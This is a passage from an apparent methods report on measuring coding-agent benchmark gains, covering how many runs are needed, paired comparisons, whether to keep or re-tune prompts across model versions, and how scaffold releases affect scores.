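By convention, a gain is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the evaluator would detect it only about half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To detect it 80% of the time, the true gain $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. That makes 2.8 in total:

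$$\delta = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma = 1.5$ points, the median in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each configuration. Detecting a gain half that size takes four times as many, about 36.

An interaction combines four averages, so its variance is $4\sigma^2/n$ and the number of runs in each cell of the two-by-two table is

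$$n = 4\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

| Size of the effect | Runs per configuration, simple difference | Runs per configuration, interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 71 |
| 2 points | 9 | 18 |
| 3 points | 4 | 8 |
| 6 points | 1 | 2 |

In the invented example, one run of each model is about enough to detect the 6-point model effect with the January prompt. Detecting the 3-point interaction takes about eight runs in each of the four cells, or 32 in all. With one run per cell, the interaction's standard error would be 3 points, as large as the interaction.

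The model's share averaged over both orders, 7.5 points in the example, is easier to measure. It uses all four scores, so its standard error with one run per cell is 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for the model effect with a single prompt. An evaluator can therefore have good evidence that the new model helps on average without knowing whether its benefit depends on the prompt.

All these numbers were calculated as if the evaluator knew $\sigma$, which can't be estimated from a single run. Three runs are not much better. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true value of $\sigma$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 9.4 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends calculating the variance across runs on each task and averaging over the tasks, instead of comparing a handful of total scores. In a simulated example with 100 tasks and five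 runs, the usual estimate of the variance was about 500 times as variable as the averaged one.

The usual four or five runs are enough to detect large gains but not small ones. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task, while the coding benchmark DeepSWE uses four. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two models for coding agents, also averages four runs because single scores can vary widely. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, four runs of each configuration can reliably detect a gain of about 3 points. If it is 3.6 points, a gain must exceed 6 points to be reliably detected, even with five runs of each.

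Too few runs can also exaggerate the gains an evaluator finds. With one run of each configuration and $\sigma = 1.5$, a difference has to exceed 4.2 points to be significant, so a real 2-point gain can pass only if random variation more than doubles it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) compared two configurations on five tasks. One led by 0.054 after a single run of each, but with three runs of each the lead fell to 0.0035, and a 0.300 advantage on one task disappeared.

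Detecting a gain is also easier than measuring its size precisely. After nine runs of each configuration, a measured gain of 2 points still has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.4. Any percentage share calculated from that gain is at least as uncertain.

### Whether the gain holds on other tasks

The formulas above concern the tasks in the benchmark. With enough runs, an evaluator can measure almost exactly how well a tool does on those tasks, but the tool might do better or worse on another set of similar tasks.

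Miller separates these two kinds of uncertainty by imagining that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample from a much larger collection. If the tool attempts each of $N$ tasks $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{K}\right).$$

More runs reduce only the error from run-to-run variation. Some error also comes from certain tasks being harder than others, and only adding tasks can reduce it. Suppose the January configuration scores 40% on 500 tasks, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. As an estimate of its score on similar tasks, one run has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Unlimited runs would lower that only to 1.6 points.

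Whether uncertainty about tasks matters depends on the question. A team checking that an edit has not broken its own fixed set of tests can ignore other tasks, but anyone claiming that a new model is better at programming has to consider them. Published error bars often apply only to the fixed set of tasks tested. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) states that its intervals describe run-to-run variation on its chosen tasks, 28 from one benchmark and 26 from another. Wang criticises the confidence intervals in the original Terminal-Bench paper for leaving out uncertainty about tasks.

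Much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks cancels out when an evaluator compares two configurations on the same tasks. If the same tasks are hard for both, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and affects their difference much less. The evaluator can account for this with a paired comparison, subtracting the two results on each task before calculating the standard error.

Suppose that in one run of each configuration on 500 tasks, 100 tasks are solved only in June and 40 only in January. The gain is 60 tasks, or 12 points. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of tasks solved by only one configuration, the paired standard error is

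$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}},$$

which is about 2.3 points here. An unpaired calculation, which treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of tasks, gives 3.1. Most of the 2.3 is run-to-run noise. If both configurations have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, unlimited runs would reduce the paired standard error to about 0.9.

Wang shows how much pairing and averaging can help together, using two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, still short of significance. Also averaging each task's results over five successive stages of training raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

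Pairing does not reduce the number of runs in the earlier table. Those numbers already assume that both configurations work on the same tasks, and luck in one run is independent of luck in another. Pairing also requires identical tasks. Jarmak abandoned one planned paired comparison because one configuration would have worked on an altered copy of the code and the other on the original.

Even a paired standard error may be too small. A 2025 position paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warns that the usual formulas tend to underestimate uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred tasks. They can also underestimate it when tasks are related. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so they probably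 provide less independent evidence than 500 unrelated tasks would.

The flight-delay study shows how a result can weaken on new data. *Identical Runs, Different Results* first tested the agents' programs on flights from 2006, the same year as the data the agents had used to check their work. A larger model improved the score by 0.0091. When the researchers retrained the same programs and tested them on flights from 2007, the improvement was only 0.0027. On the 2006 data, the agent pi also gained more from the larger model than OpenCode did, by 3.3 standard errors. On the 2007 data, this difference was 1.3 standard errors, too small to distinguish from noise.

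### A thousand runs of January and June

Suppose an evaluator runs the January and June configurations 1,000 times each. With $\sigma = 1.5$, the standard error of the gain is 0.07 points. The evaluator can then be confident that the gain on these tasks is between about 11.9 and 12.1 points, which luck can't plausibly explain.

The evaluator still can't tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the prompt, because neither model has been tried with the other's prompt. On a 500-task benchmark, the current experiment takes a million attempts. Running all four combinations of model and prompt eight times each would take 16,000 attempts and would measure the model effect, the prompt effect and the interaction between them.

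Repeating runs averages out noise, which raises some scores and lowers others, but it doesn't remove the effect of a confounding change, which is the same on every run. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing time and memory limits raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by about 5 to 10 points. If an evaluator had used strict limits in January and none in June, that advantage would have remained in the June average even after 1,000 runs.

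The flight-delay study had a milder version of this problem. The larger model's gain of 0.0091, based on about 150 runs of each model, was 7.1 standard errors from zero. But the researchers tested the two models on consecutive days through an outside service, which could have changed in between. More runs on the same schedule would not have ruled that out. A much smaller comparison, in which runs of both models overlapped on a single day, gave better evidence. It found a gain of 0.0075 from eight runs of one model and nine of the other. That was only 1.7 standard errors from zero, too noisy to prove a gain by itself, but a change between days could not explain it. Evaluators can get the same protection with many runs by alternating between configurations throughout the test.

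## Keeping the same base prompt across model versions

The simplest way to separate the effect of a model change from that of a prompt change is to keep the prompt the same. The evaluator writes and stores a base prompt before the first wave, then gives it word for word to every later model. In the invented example, June's new model scores 46% with January's prompt, compared with 40% for the old model.

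The argument for doing this has three steps:

1. Both models receive the same input.
2. The scaffold, settings, tasks and grading are also the same, and repeated runs have averaged out the luck, so the difference in score comes from the model.
3. The difference therefore measures how much the model has improved.

Using the same base prompt doesn't always give models the same input, because some models require special markers around an instruction and others don't. In a coding tool, the inputs also differ after the opening text, because the scaffold sends each model's own replies back to it. This second difference is harmless because the model causes it.

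The second step is sound if the evaluator has held everything else constant, but the third isn't. The new model gained 6 points with the January prompt and 9 with the June prompt, and the model caused both differences. Keeping the prompt constant prevents it from causing a difference between two scores, but the size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, still depends on which prompt the evaluator kept.

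### Five prompts and three pairs of models

In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig gave the same five kinds of prompt to an older and a newer model from each of three families. The models had to write Python functions from real open-source projects. The zero-shot prompt contained only the task and a request for one block of code. The few-shot prompt added two examples. For chain-of-thought, the researchers asked the model to explain its answer step by step, and for contrastive chain-of-thought they also supplied two good explanations and two wrong ones. For program-of-thought, they asked for the reasoning steps in code.

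Each model attempted every task three times with each prompt. The study dropped 23 tasks on which at least one attempt produced no usable code, which left 195. The table shows how many more tasks the newer model solved than the older one, calculated here from the paper's counts averaged over the three runs.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o | Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Mistral-7B to Mistral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
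| Zero-shot | +1.0 | +0.7 | +11.7 |
| Few-shot | −5.0 | +6.3 | +13.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | +0.3 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Contrastive chain-of-thought | +2.0 | +9.0 | +17.0 |
| Program-of-thought | +4.3 | −1.0 | +3.0 |

An evaluator who used the same prompt for both models would have found GPT-4o worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo with the few-shot prompt, better with program-of-thought, and almost the same with the zero-shot prompt.

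Some of these differences are larger than the run-to-run noise. Pooled over the ten GPT configurations, the standard deviation between runs is about 1.4 tasks, so the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.1. The few-shot loss is then 4.4 standard errors from zero and the program-of-thought gain is 3.9, while the zero-shot gain is less than one. The few-shot result is less certain because GPT-4o's three few-shot runs were unusually far apart, at 88, 85 and 82 tasks. If the noise is estimated from the few-shot runs alone, the loss is 2.5 standard errors, which is not strong evidence from three runs of each model. But the few-shot loss and the program-of-thought gain differ by 9.3 tasks, more than four standard errors on either calculation, so the benefit of upgrading depended on the prompt.

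That conclusion holds for these 195 tasks but may not hold for Python functions in general. If the two models' results differed on 20 tasks, for example, the paired standard error for similar tasks would be about 4.5 tasks, so a net loss of five could plausibly be due to chance.

The paper's summary figures measure the interaction between model and prompt, not the model effect. Each figure is the difference between two models' percentage gains over the zero-shot prompt. For few-shot prompting in the GPT family, the figure is −7.4, because the examples raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by 10.2% over zero-shot and GPT-4o's by only 2.8%. This is easy to misread as GPT-4o solving 7.4% fewer tasks. For chain-of-thought in the Mistral family, the figure is −13.8, yet Mistral-Large solved two more tasks with that prompt than Mistral-7B did.

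The Mistral comparison also has problems. Mistral-Large has about 123 billion parameters and Mistral-7B about 7 billion, so Mistral-Large is hardly an updated version of the same model. Mistral-7B's prompts also had instruction markers, while Mistral-Large's did not. All six models are now old, and GPT-4o scored lower in Rudyk and colleagues' study than in the one it partly replicated.

### Newer models and whole coding agents

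Published tests on 2026 models mostly compare rival models instead of successive versions, but they show the same dependence on the prompt. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) studies the notes that developers leave in a project for coding agents, such as which files do what and how to run the tests. It compares no notes, general notes, and notes tuned to a particular model. To tune the notes, the model invented bugs, tried to fix them and judged its own attempts, and the notes were then edited to address its failures.

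Two models of similar size attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the same scaffold. The scores for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B are averages of four runs, and those for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano come from a single run.

| Notes given to the agent | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 28.4% | +2.9 |
| General notes | 28.3% | 24.6% | −3.7 |
| Notes tuned on Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 13.2% | −19.8 |
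| Notes tuned on the model itself | 33.0% | 27.0% | −6.0 |

Nemotron is ahead without notes and behind with them. If the standard deviation between runs is about 1.5 points, the gaps in the first two rows are around two standard errors, so either could be partly luck, but the 19.8-point gap is too large for luck to explain.

Nemotron did badly with Qwen's notes because, given detailed instructions, it often wrote about what it would do instead of issuing a command. The number of patches it produced in the normal way fell from 351 to 174, but about 38% of those patches solved the task, the same share as with its own notes. An evaluator who saw only the two scores, 33.0% and 13.2%, might have concluded that Nemotron was much worse at fixing bugs.

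*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 559 chess puzzles. With the same one-sentence instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 31.7% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3%. The study then applied the same six automatic prompt optimisers to each model. These programs propose changes to a prompt, test them on practice puzzles and keep those that work. Flash Lite rose to 33.9% with its best optimiser, but none improved Luna's average. Luna therefore leads by about 5 points when both models use the same prompt, but trails by about 2 when each uses its best prompt.

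A fixed prompt is much less likely to mislead when the models differ widely in ability. The much older GPT-4o mini solved about 6% of the puzzles, and Luna beat it by at least 17 points whichever optimiser's prompts each model used. Successive versions of one model are often closer than that, and when they are, the choice of prompt can determine which version scores higher.

### Fixed, re-tuned, or re-tuned on equal terms

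An evaluator has three sensible policies: keep one prompt for all models, re-tune it only for each new model, or re-tune it for all models, old and new, with the same budget for each.

Keeping the prompt fixed takes little effort, lets anyone repeat the test, and prevents evaluators from raising a favoured model's score by working harder on its prompt. It also shows a team how a new model would perform if they switched to it and changed nothing else. Re-tuning adds random variation, because two searches for a better prompt can produce different prompts. When Lesort and colleagues ran one optimiser, COPRO, three times for Flash Lite, the scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, compared with 0.6 for the fixed prompt. Running the final prompt many times doesn't remove this variation, so the evaluator has to repeat the search as well.

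The case for re-tuning is that the makers of coding tools do it, and few would choose to sell a new model with last year's prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) points out that a single static prompt measures only one way of using a model, which may not be a good one. Old workarounds can also become unnecessary. Mozumder (2026), in *What Survives the Next Model?*, found that a newer model with one automatically written prompt beat elaborate software engineering techniques from about a year earlier in 37% to 63% of the papers examined. Because the model and the technique changed together, the result doesn't show how much either contributed, but it does suggest that keeping an elaborate base prompt is risky.

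Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues make the strongest empirical case for re-tuning in *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026). They ranked five models from 2024 on eight sets of tasks, including maths problems, database queries and questions about product documentation, then optimised the instructions for each model and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the order is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed. The average was 0.23, so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. On the maths problems, a different model came first after optimisation. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because they ran each optimisation only once.

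Re-tuning the prompt for only the new model creates a different bias. In an experiment with embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, *One prompt is not enough* (2026) gave one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults. This alone changed the rankings. A company does much the same thing when it spends weeks on the prompt for its new model and reruns the old model with an old prompt.

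Equal budgets are fairer, but evaluators have to decide whether to equalize the number of candidate prompts, the number of test attempts, spending or engineers' hours. Equalizing one can leave the others very unequal when one model is slower or more expensive. Both models should also start from the same plain prompt. If the search starts from the January prompt, the old model benefits from the work that went into that prompt before the budget began.

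The software that writes the candidate prompts may also help one model more than others. In the chess study, Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed the new instructions, and Flash Lite, a smaller model from the same family, gained most. The shared family is probably not the main reason, because two optimisers that only add examples and don't use Gemini 3.5 Flash raised Flash Lite's score by 6.1 and 6.9 points. An evaluator could check for this effect by repeating the search with another company's model writing the prompts.

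When an evaluator re-tunes a prompt, the version chosen may also score highest partly by luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested 36 alternative prompts for detecting toxic comments. The best one appeared to raise accuracy on the worst-scoring group of comments by 1.9 percentage points. Even if none of the 36 had been better than the original, the best would have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average. The evaluator should therefore choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

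### Whether an old prompt favours the old model

A common objection to keeping the same base prompt is that it favors the first model over later ones, because whoever wrote it added instructions to prevent the mistakes they saw the first model make.

Marchenko and Somov found strong evidence that this can happen. They started with four optimised prompts that had significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the group of examples where it was initially least accurate. For two prompts that group was comments in Amharic, and for the other two it was one genre of English text. They then ran the prompts unchanged on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B, whose accuracy with the original prompt was about the same as Gemma's. None of the gains carried over. All four prompts lowered accuracy on GPT-4o mini, and three lowered it on Qwen3-235B. In all eight comparisons, the prompt's effect on accuracy was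 3.8 to 9.8 points better on Gemma than on the other model.

A lucky choice of prompt can't easily explain this, because luck would make a gain shrink towards zero on another model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. An evaluator who used one of these prompts as the base prompt would have underestimated both other models on those examples.

Other prompts carry over quite well. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) reports that prompts developed on Qwen3-8B usually kept a meaningful part of their benefit on Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents received written lessons from earlier tasks. GPT-5-mini's average score on three benchmarks rose from 51.5% without lessons to 51.8% with lessons from DeepSeek V3.2, 52.8% with lessons from Qwen3-Coder and 54.3% with its own. In the code experiments of Faisal and colleagues,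 models also gained more from advice based on their own mistakes.

The chess results were more mixed. Of 49 trials in which a model used a prompt optimised for a different one, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. The prompt developed for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, raised the scores of all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.6%, above the 16.3% that DeepSeek averaged with its own best optimiser. Flash Lite's prompt had produced the largest gain on its own model, but it lowered the scores of five of the other seven.

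*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* provides the best evidence from a working product for keeping the old prompt. It describes a model migration for a Verint service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. With the prompt engineers had developed for Claude 3 Haiku, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite answered correctly more often than Haiku did, by an estimated 4.9 points on the company's own test and 4.8 on the public HotpotQA test.

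Re-tuning this prompt with Amazon's optimiser raised Nova's accuracy by 2.5 points on the first test and lowered it by 3.3 on the second. Putting key instructions in capital letters raised it by 2.6 and 1.7 points, but both 90% intervals included zero. On the company's own test these intervals were more than 8 points wide, so the test could have missed a useful improvement. The result shows that an old prompt can be good enough for a new model, but it is weaker evidence that the old prompt was the best one available.

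A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that facts about a task help any model, while corrections for one model's habits may not help another. Verint's prompt mainly told the model to answer from the supplied sources and in a set format. Qwen's notes for coding agents prescribed a detailed way of working, which Nemotron handled badly. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on successive versions of a coding model, but it gives evaluators a reason to keep the base prompt short and limited to what the task requires.

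People sometimes defend a fixed prompt by calling its result a lower bound, since re-tuning could only help the new model. This is true if the January prompt is already the best possible prompt for the old model. Let $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ be the best prompts for the two models. If $P_{\text{old}}$ is the January prompt, then

$$S(\text{new}, P_{\text{new}}) - S(\text{old}, P_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; S(\text{new}, \text{January}) - S(\text{old}, \text{January}),$$

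because the new model scores at least as high with its best prompt as with January's. But the January prompt is rarely the best. If a better one would have raised the old model from 40% to 48%, and the new model can reach 52%, the gain between well-tuned models is 4 points. The fixed prompt's 6 points would then be too high.

### When a better prompt only fixes the format

A grader can't give credit for an answer it can't read, so a prompt can raise a score by making answers easier to read, even if they are no more correct.

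In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) used GEPA, a popular prompt optimiser, to improve the instructions for a small Gemma model that had to label online comments. The new prompt scored better under the main grader, which required the labels in a set order. When the researchers graded the same answers without regard to order, most of the improvement disappeared, because the prompt had mainly led the model to list its labels in the required order. Two other methods, which add learned numbers to the model's input instead of rewriting the words, kept their gains when order was ignored.

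Output format can also make a new model look better at coding when the prompt stays the same. Suppose the old model returns a gradable patch on 80% of tasks with the January prompt, and half of those patches are right. Its score is $0.80 \times 0.50 = 40\%$. If the new model returns a gradable patch on 92% of tasks and half of those are right, it scores 46%. The whole 6-point gain comes from returning more gradable patches, and one extra sentence in the prompt might have given the old model the same gain.

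Shepard and Albrecht found something similar with Qwen3.5. Their tuned notes raised the share of tasks with a gradable patch from 41.7% to 56.2%, but about 60% of the gradable patches were correct with or without the notes. Better formatting probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because a patch could also be ungradable if it didn't fit the project's files or crashed the tests. The researchers think the notes also helped the agent find the right place to make a change.

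A patch that can't be applied is useless to a customer, so gains from producing more patches that apply are worth having, but they don't show that the model has become better at programming. Evaluators can separate these gains from improvements in programming by publishing the share of gradable answers alongside the score and by regrading the stored answers with a more lenient parser.

Evaluators may also want to allow small format repairs to an otherwise fixed prompt. Verint rejected two of OpenAI's open models because they could not consistently produce the required XML. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but the engineers quickly fixed it by adding examples of correct output to its prompt. A strict rule against changing the prompt would have excluded Qwen3-32B, which they went on to choose as the service's main replacement model.

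### Two series and several wordings

An evaluator with enough money can report two series of scores, one using a fixed prompt and one using a re-tuned prompt.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed series: current model, January prompt | 40 | 46 |
| Re-tuned series: current model, current prompt | 40 | 52 |
| Old model, re-tuned in June with the same budget | | 45 |

The fixed series shows the 6-point gain from replacing only the model, and the re-tuned series shows the product's full 12-point gain. The last row, which also uses an invented score, shows how much of the 12 points was available without the new model. If the same tuning effort raises the old model to 45%, tuning alone would have gained 5 points, and the new model is 7 points better when both are tuned. Without that row, readers may credit the new model with the gains from tuning.

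The fixed series still depends on one wording of the base prompt. To reduce this dependence, the evaluator can write several paraphrases of the prompt, run all of them on every model, and report the average and range of the model effect.

Keeping the same prompt is likely to matter most when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, tested 15 models with three versions of its prompts. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. The strongest and weakest groups of models stayed separate with all three versions, but some models in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, moved by up to seven places.

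Using more wordings need not mean more runs. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true model effect from one wording to another, and $\sigma$ the run-to-run standard deviation. With $m$ wordings and $r$ runs of each wording on each model, the standard error of the average model effect is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{mr}}.$$

If both standard deviations are 1.5 points, ten runs per model with a single wording give a standard error of about 1.6 points. Splitting the same ten runs evenly across five wordings reduces it to about 0.9. If the aim is to learn how the models compare across reasonable prompts, using several wordings is better.

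The evaluator should choose the wordings before testing the new model and report results for all of them, since dropping the unflattering ones would reintroduce the selection problem. It also helps to have a person check that the wordings all ask for the same thing. *PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) tested GPT-4o on five versions of each of 164 short programming problems, running each version ten times. Reformatting the problems, for instance as JSON, helped slightly. But when a Mistral AI model reworded the descriptions to improve them, GPT-4o solved significantly fewer problems.

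The five prompts in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* differ too much to count as paraphrases, but averaging over them helps show whether one model is better than another across different kinds of prompt. Mistral-Large's average advantage over Mistral-7B is 9.5 tasks, with a standard error of about 3 based on the variation between prompts. GPT-4o's average advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo is 0.5 tasks, with a standard error of about 1.5. On these tasks, the results are good evidence that Mistral-Large was better than Mistral-7B across the prompts, but hardly any evidence that GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

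## Keeping the model fixed while the scaffold changes

A constant base prompt helps an evaluator measure a change of model. To measure a change of scaffold, the evaluator can instead run one exact model version in successive scaffold releases. If January's release solves 40% of the tasks and June's solves 43% with the same model, the 3-point gain comes from the scaffold changes, apart from run-to-run noise.

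A release often includes a new system prompt and new default settings as well as new code, and this test measures their combined effect on only one model. A tool's makers may tune later releases to newer models, so an old model could gain less from them than newer ones would. The reverse problem can occur when an old base prompt doesn't suit a new model.

### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted the releases of five open-source scaffolds up to February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18.0 releases a week, Codex 12.4, Gemini CLI 10.3, Qwen Code 10.0 and OpenHands CLI 1.5. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, averaged 0.8. The highest counts can include test builds that few customers install. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but fewer than 50 of them, about 1.5 a week, seem to have been stable versions.

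The researchers then tested 35 stable releases of Qwen Code, from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3, with one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. They ran the model on their own server, so nobody else could change it. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of 600 seconds per attempt, for a total of 3,500 attempts. The researchers chose 20 easy tasks, 25 medium ones and five hard ones to match the mix in the full benchmark.

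The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with scores ranging from 23% to 39%. The rank correlation between release order and score was 0.208, where 1 means every release beat the one before it and 0 means scores had no tendency to rise or fall. A correlation at least this far from zero would appear by chance about 23% of the time (p = 0.231), so the study found no significant trend.

Token use did rise, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, an increase of over 70%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues point to two causes. The text sent at the start of each task grew by about 8%, and later releases took 18% more turns. Because the scaffold resends the whole history at every turn, token use grows faster than the number of turns. Even so, these two changes would probably raise token use by only 30% to 40%, so something else,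 such as longer tool results, likely contributed.

One of the clearest changes came between v0.1.4 and v0.1.5, released a day apart. Both solved 26.0% of the tasks, but tokens per task rose by 52%, from 216,600 to 329,900, and tool requests rose from 7.3 to 10.6. The paper's discussion section gives the token increase as 139%, which does not match its own figures. Version 0.1.5 had rewritten search tools and a different way of presenting tool results to the model. Both changes passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the software works but not how many tokens it uses.

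### Were the ups and downs just noise?

Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that the score changes came from the releases, not from luck. They report that the two runs either both solved a task or both failed it 87.7% of the time, and they found no significant difference between the first runs and the second runs as groups.

The second finding tells us little, because two groups of runs of the same releases should have similar averages however noisy the individual runs are. The first gives a way to calculate the noise. Two identical runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, or about six of the 50. In another study of coding scaffolds, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found a similar rate of 13% on a set of difficult tasks. For a single run, a disagreement rate of 12.3% implies a standard deviation of

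$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.123}{2 \times 50}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The average of two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. By this recalculation, 35 identical releases would be expected to span about 10 points from the lowest score to the highest.

The actual span was 16 points. Luck alone would produce a span that wide in fewer than one in 300 such studies, so the researchers are probably right that some releases really differed. A rough estimate from the span puts the standard deviation of the real differences at about 3 points, similar to the noise in each score.

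It is much harder to tell which releases differed, because the difference between two releases' scores has a standard error of 3.5 points. The paper describes the rise from 27% to 34% between v0.5.0 and v0.5.1 as the largest improvement in a single release. But across 34 steps from one release to the next, the largest rise expected from luck alone is about 7 points. The researchers suggest that a five-line change to the default sampling settings may have helped. That is possible, but two runs aren't enough to show it.

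Elsewhere, the paper gives v0.5.0's score as 32.5%. It reports 39.4% for the previous release, so the drop was either about 7 points, which could easily be chance, or about 12, which would be hard to explain by chance.

The researchers left out v0.0.11 because a bug had severely restricted the tools available to the model. Excluding it made the series easier to interpret, but the bug was also a scaffold change, and it would have affected anyone who installed that release. The 16-point span may therefore understate how much a release can affect results.

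### What a study of this size can miss

The scaffold may have kept improving even though the trend was not significant. If scores scatter around a trend as widely as the 16-point span suggests, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a steady rise of about 6 points between the first release and the last. It would usually miss a rise of 3 points, a tenth of the average score.

Comparisons between two particular releases are even weaker. With two runs of 50 tasks each, an evaluator can detect a difference 80% of the time only if the true difference is at least about 10 points, so the equal scores of v0.1.4 and v0.1.5 are consistent with a real gain or loss of several points. The evidence that v0.1.5 used more tokens is much stronger than the evidence that it solved no more tasks.

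The 600-second time limit may also have hidden some improvement. Later releases took more turns, so the limit could have cut off more of their attempts. Customers who let the tool work longer might have seen a benefit that did not appear in the study.

A smaller test by Liu and Han suggests that the result is not limited to Qwen Code or weak models. They ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using a current release of Claude Code and one from September 2025. The current release solved 36, 35 and 35 tasks in three runs, and the older one solved 34 in a single run. The older release predates Opus 5, so its makers could not have tuned it to that model.

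The old release also cost less than half as much per task, mainly because its default settings left extended thinking off, so the model wrote about a quarter as much text. An evaluator who wanted to isolate the effect of the scaffold's code would have to set the thinking level explicitly in both releases.

This test could also have missed a useful improvement. Liu and Han calculate that, at the usual rate of disagreement between runs, a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 447 tasks, it detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

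### When changing the scaffold makes a large difference

Some scaffold changes have large, obvious effects. A coding tool's history can fill the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, before the work is done. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two ways of handling this in a scaffold called Yuj, using the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

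The control version sent the model the full history and stopped when the context window was full. The other version started shortening old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It left the four newest results whole and cut older ones down to their beginning and end, keeping less text the older they were. It also reminded the model to try something else when the model got stuck, and corrected or blocked certain commands. The table shows how many tasks each version solved.

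| Context window | Full history | Shortened history and other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, the new version solved 34 tasks that the control missed and missed five that the control solved. That difference is large enough to rule out luck, even with one run of each version. The gain at 43,008 tokens is less certain (p = 0.061), and there was no gain at 262,144 tokens.

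The new version helped mainly by letting the model keep working. With the smallest context window, the model took about twice as many turns as in the control and used more than twice as many tokens. With the largest, fewer than 1% of tasks filled the window in either version, so the shortening could prevent few such cases.

This produces a large negative interaction. The new scaffold alone adds 29 solved tasks, and the larger window alone adds 59. Together they add 58, so the interaction is −30 tasks, or about −18 percentage points. Lewis tested the windows one after another, so other changes may have affected the exact figure. But the pattern shows how a team could spend months improving its scaffold's memory, which would help the old model, and then lose that benefit when it switched to a model with a larger window. The switch would also appear to add less than it would in a simple scaffold.

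The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from shortening tool results, because the reminders and command corrections changed at the same time. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers built a simple scaffold and changed how it handled the history while keeping the rest the same. Shortening or summarising the history helped most when the context window was small, and most of the benefit came from preventing runs from ending when the window overflowed. One version also stored the removed text so that the model could retrieve it, but the models rarely did, and accuracy did not improve.

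### Which part of the scaffold carries the gain?

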